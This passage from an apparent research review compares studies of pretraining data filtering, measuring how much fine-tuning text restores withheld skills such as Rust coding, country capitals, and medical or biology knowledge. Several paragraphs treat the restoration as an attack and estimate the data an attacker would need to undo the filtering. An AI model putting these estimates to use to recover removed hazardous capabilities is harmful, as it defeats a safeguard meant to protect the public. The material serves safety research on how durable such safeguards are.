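The largest test of how much training it takes to teach a withheld skill later used models with 7 billion weights, and the skill was naming the capitals of countries. Marosi and Antal switched off the training signal whenever a capital's name appeared within 128 tokens after its country. They later restored the signal at six points in each of two training runs. The table shows how many tokens the models then needed to reach a score of 0.20, as a share of what a fully taught model needed from the start. Fully taught models finished at 0.33 and 0.39.

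| Training before the signal returned | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion tokens or less (three checkpoints) | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1.5 billion | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| 2.1 billion | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| 3.4 billion | 1.8% | 1.1% |

General progress could help the model learn even capitals, which seem arbitrary, because a sentence that mentions Paris before France could still train it on both names. The model therefore had many ways of learning the connection. When the researchers assigned each country the wrong capital, the last checkpoint needed 12 times as many tokens to learn the false pairs as the true ones. Learning the false pairs from the start took only 1.3 times as many.

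To test a more practical skill, Marosi and Antal filtered out documents containing the programming language Rust, leaving 3% of the usual amount. The filtered 7-billion-weight model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, against 76% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training the filtered model on ordinary, unfiltered text. It closed half of the gap with 9.4 million tokens, 2.1% of the 450 million that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy. The corresponding figures were 3.4% for closing three-quarters of the gap and 13% for closing nine-tenths.

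The 2.1% figure understates how much Rust the model needed for the return, because the filter had missed about 259,000 tokens of it. Counting these, the model had seen 28% as much Rust by the halfway point as the unfiltered model had when it reached the same accuracy. Smaller models, with 20 to 300 million weights, provide a cleaner test because their filter removed every document labelled as belonging to the subject. Of 12 models trained without Rust, Chinese or astronomy, 11 closed half of the gap with 1.9–7.5% of the subject's tokens. Only one closed three-quarters of it before the experiment ended.

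The ability to write working Rust came back much more slowly than the vocabulary. At the start of the extra training, 17.6% of the filtered model's functions compiled, meaning they followed the language's rules well enough to run. After 126 million tokens, the model had closed more than three-quarters of the gap in predicting Rust terms, but still only 20.0% of its functions compiled. After 500 million tokens, 37.4% did, close to the unfiltered model's 41.1%. Someone who tested only single-word prediction would have concluded much too early that the skill had returned.

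### Why filtering looks durable in one study and cheap to undo in another

Filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* than in the experiments of Glarou and Jaggi, partly because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Weights | Text supplied | Text on the removed subject | Share of pretraining tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | 305 million | 0.055% | Still resisted on biology questions |
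| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1 billion | 0.10 million | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text |
| Marosi and Antal, Rust terms | 7 billion | 9.4 million | About 0.02 million | 0.24% | Closed half of the gap |
| Marosi and Antal, Rust functions | 7 billion | 500 million | About 1.1 million | 13% | Nearly matched the unfiltered model |

Marosi and Antal point out that the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* amounted to only 0.055% of pretraining, against up to 13% in their Rust experiment. These percentages are a poor guide to whether a longer attack would have restored the biology models' knowledge, because all the fine-tuning text in *Deep Ignorance* was about biology, whereas only about 0.2% of the text in the Rust experiment was Rust. The biology models withstood training on roughly 270 times as many tokens about the removed subject as the Rust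 model needed before its functions compiled almost as often as the unfiltered model's.

Expressing the text needed to restore a capability as a share of pretraining can also exaggerate trends. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the amount of medical text needed to undo filtering fell by about a quarter between the smallest model and the largest. As a share of pretraining, it fell to about a twelfth, mainly because the largest model had trained on nine times as much text. Someone trying to restore a capability has to find enough suitable text, so the absolute amount of text on the removed subject better measures the difficulty.

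Model size can't explain why the biology models took longer to learn the withheld skill. Marosi and Antal's account implies that larger and better-trained models should need less data to learn such a skill, and the biology models were far larger and had trained on much more text than Glarou and Jaggi's. In Rathi and Radford's results, filtering set larger models further back, but they needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to catch up. Size helps to explain both effects. As models improve in general, an ordinary model gains more from examples of the subject, which widens the gap, while a filtered model acquires more of the surrounding knowledge that makes those examples easy to learn from.

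The strength of the filter probably accounts for some of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter left some medical content in the training data, and even a small remainder can make a skill faster to learn later. Chess models that kept 3% of their training on replies to check later needed a quarter as much training to finish learning the skill as models that kept none. Rathi and Radford's token filter removed more medical content than their document filter, and the largest model trained with it needed about nine times as much medical text to recover.

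The difference in what the studies measured probably matters more. A model can lower its loss on medical text without learning much medicine, and the Rust model similarly recovered the right terms long before it could write functions that compiled. The specific facts tested in *Deep Ignorance* are harder to regain, because learning one often does little to help a model learn the next, and the rest of the training data provides few ways to work out any of them. In this respect the facts resemble Marosi and Antal's false capitals more than the true ones. No experiment has varied the measure, the filter and the model separately, so it is uncertain how much each matters.

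On this reading, the effects of filtering should last longest for facts that appear in few places and shortest for skills closely related to what the model learns anyway, as hacking is to programming.

### From single moves to dangerous skills

Almost all the skills in these experiments are narrow: answering check, closing a ring and choosing a verb form each require predicting only one token. Marosi and Antal compared removal routes only in models of up to 300 million weights, so nobody knows whether the 5- to 20-fold difference would hold in a large model. Their 7-billion-weight models had trained on fewer than 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the models of similar size in *Deep Ignorance*. The Rust result comes from a single filtered model.

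Other studies don't fill this gap. *Deep Ignorance* notes that its biology questions test factual knowledge, while causing real harm might also require a model to use tools or interpret images. Rathi and Radford similarly complain that tests of removal mostly measure what a model knows and rarely what it can do.

A dangerous project would require many steps to succeed in sequence. If each of ten steps independently has a 90% chance of success, the whole sequence succeeds 35% of the time. At 60% per step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. A model could therefore regain most of its accuracy on single steps and still fail at the whole project. The Rust functions are the closest test of this, but they are too hard for these models to give a conclusive result. Even the unfiltered model's functions passed their tests only 7.3% of the time when the comparison began.
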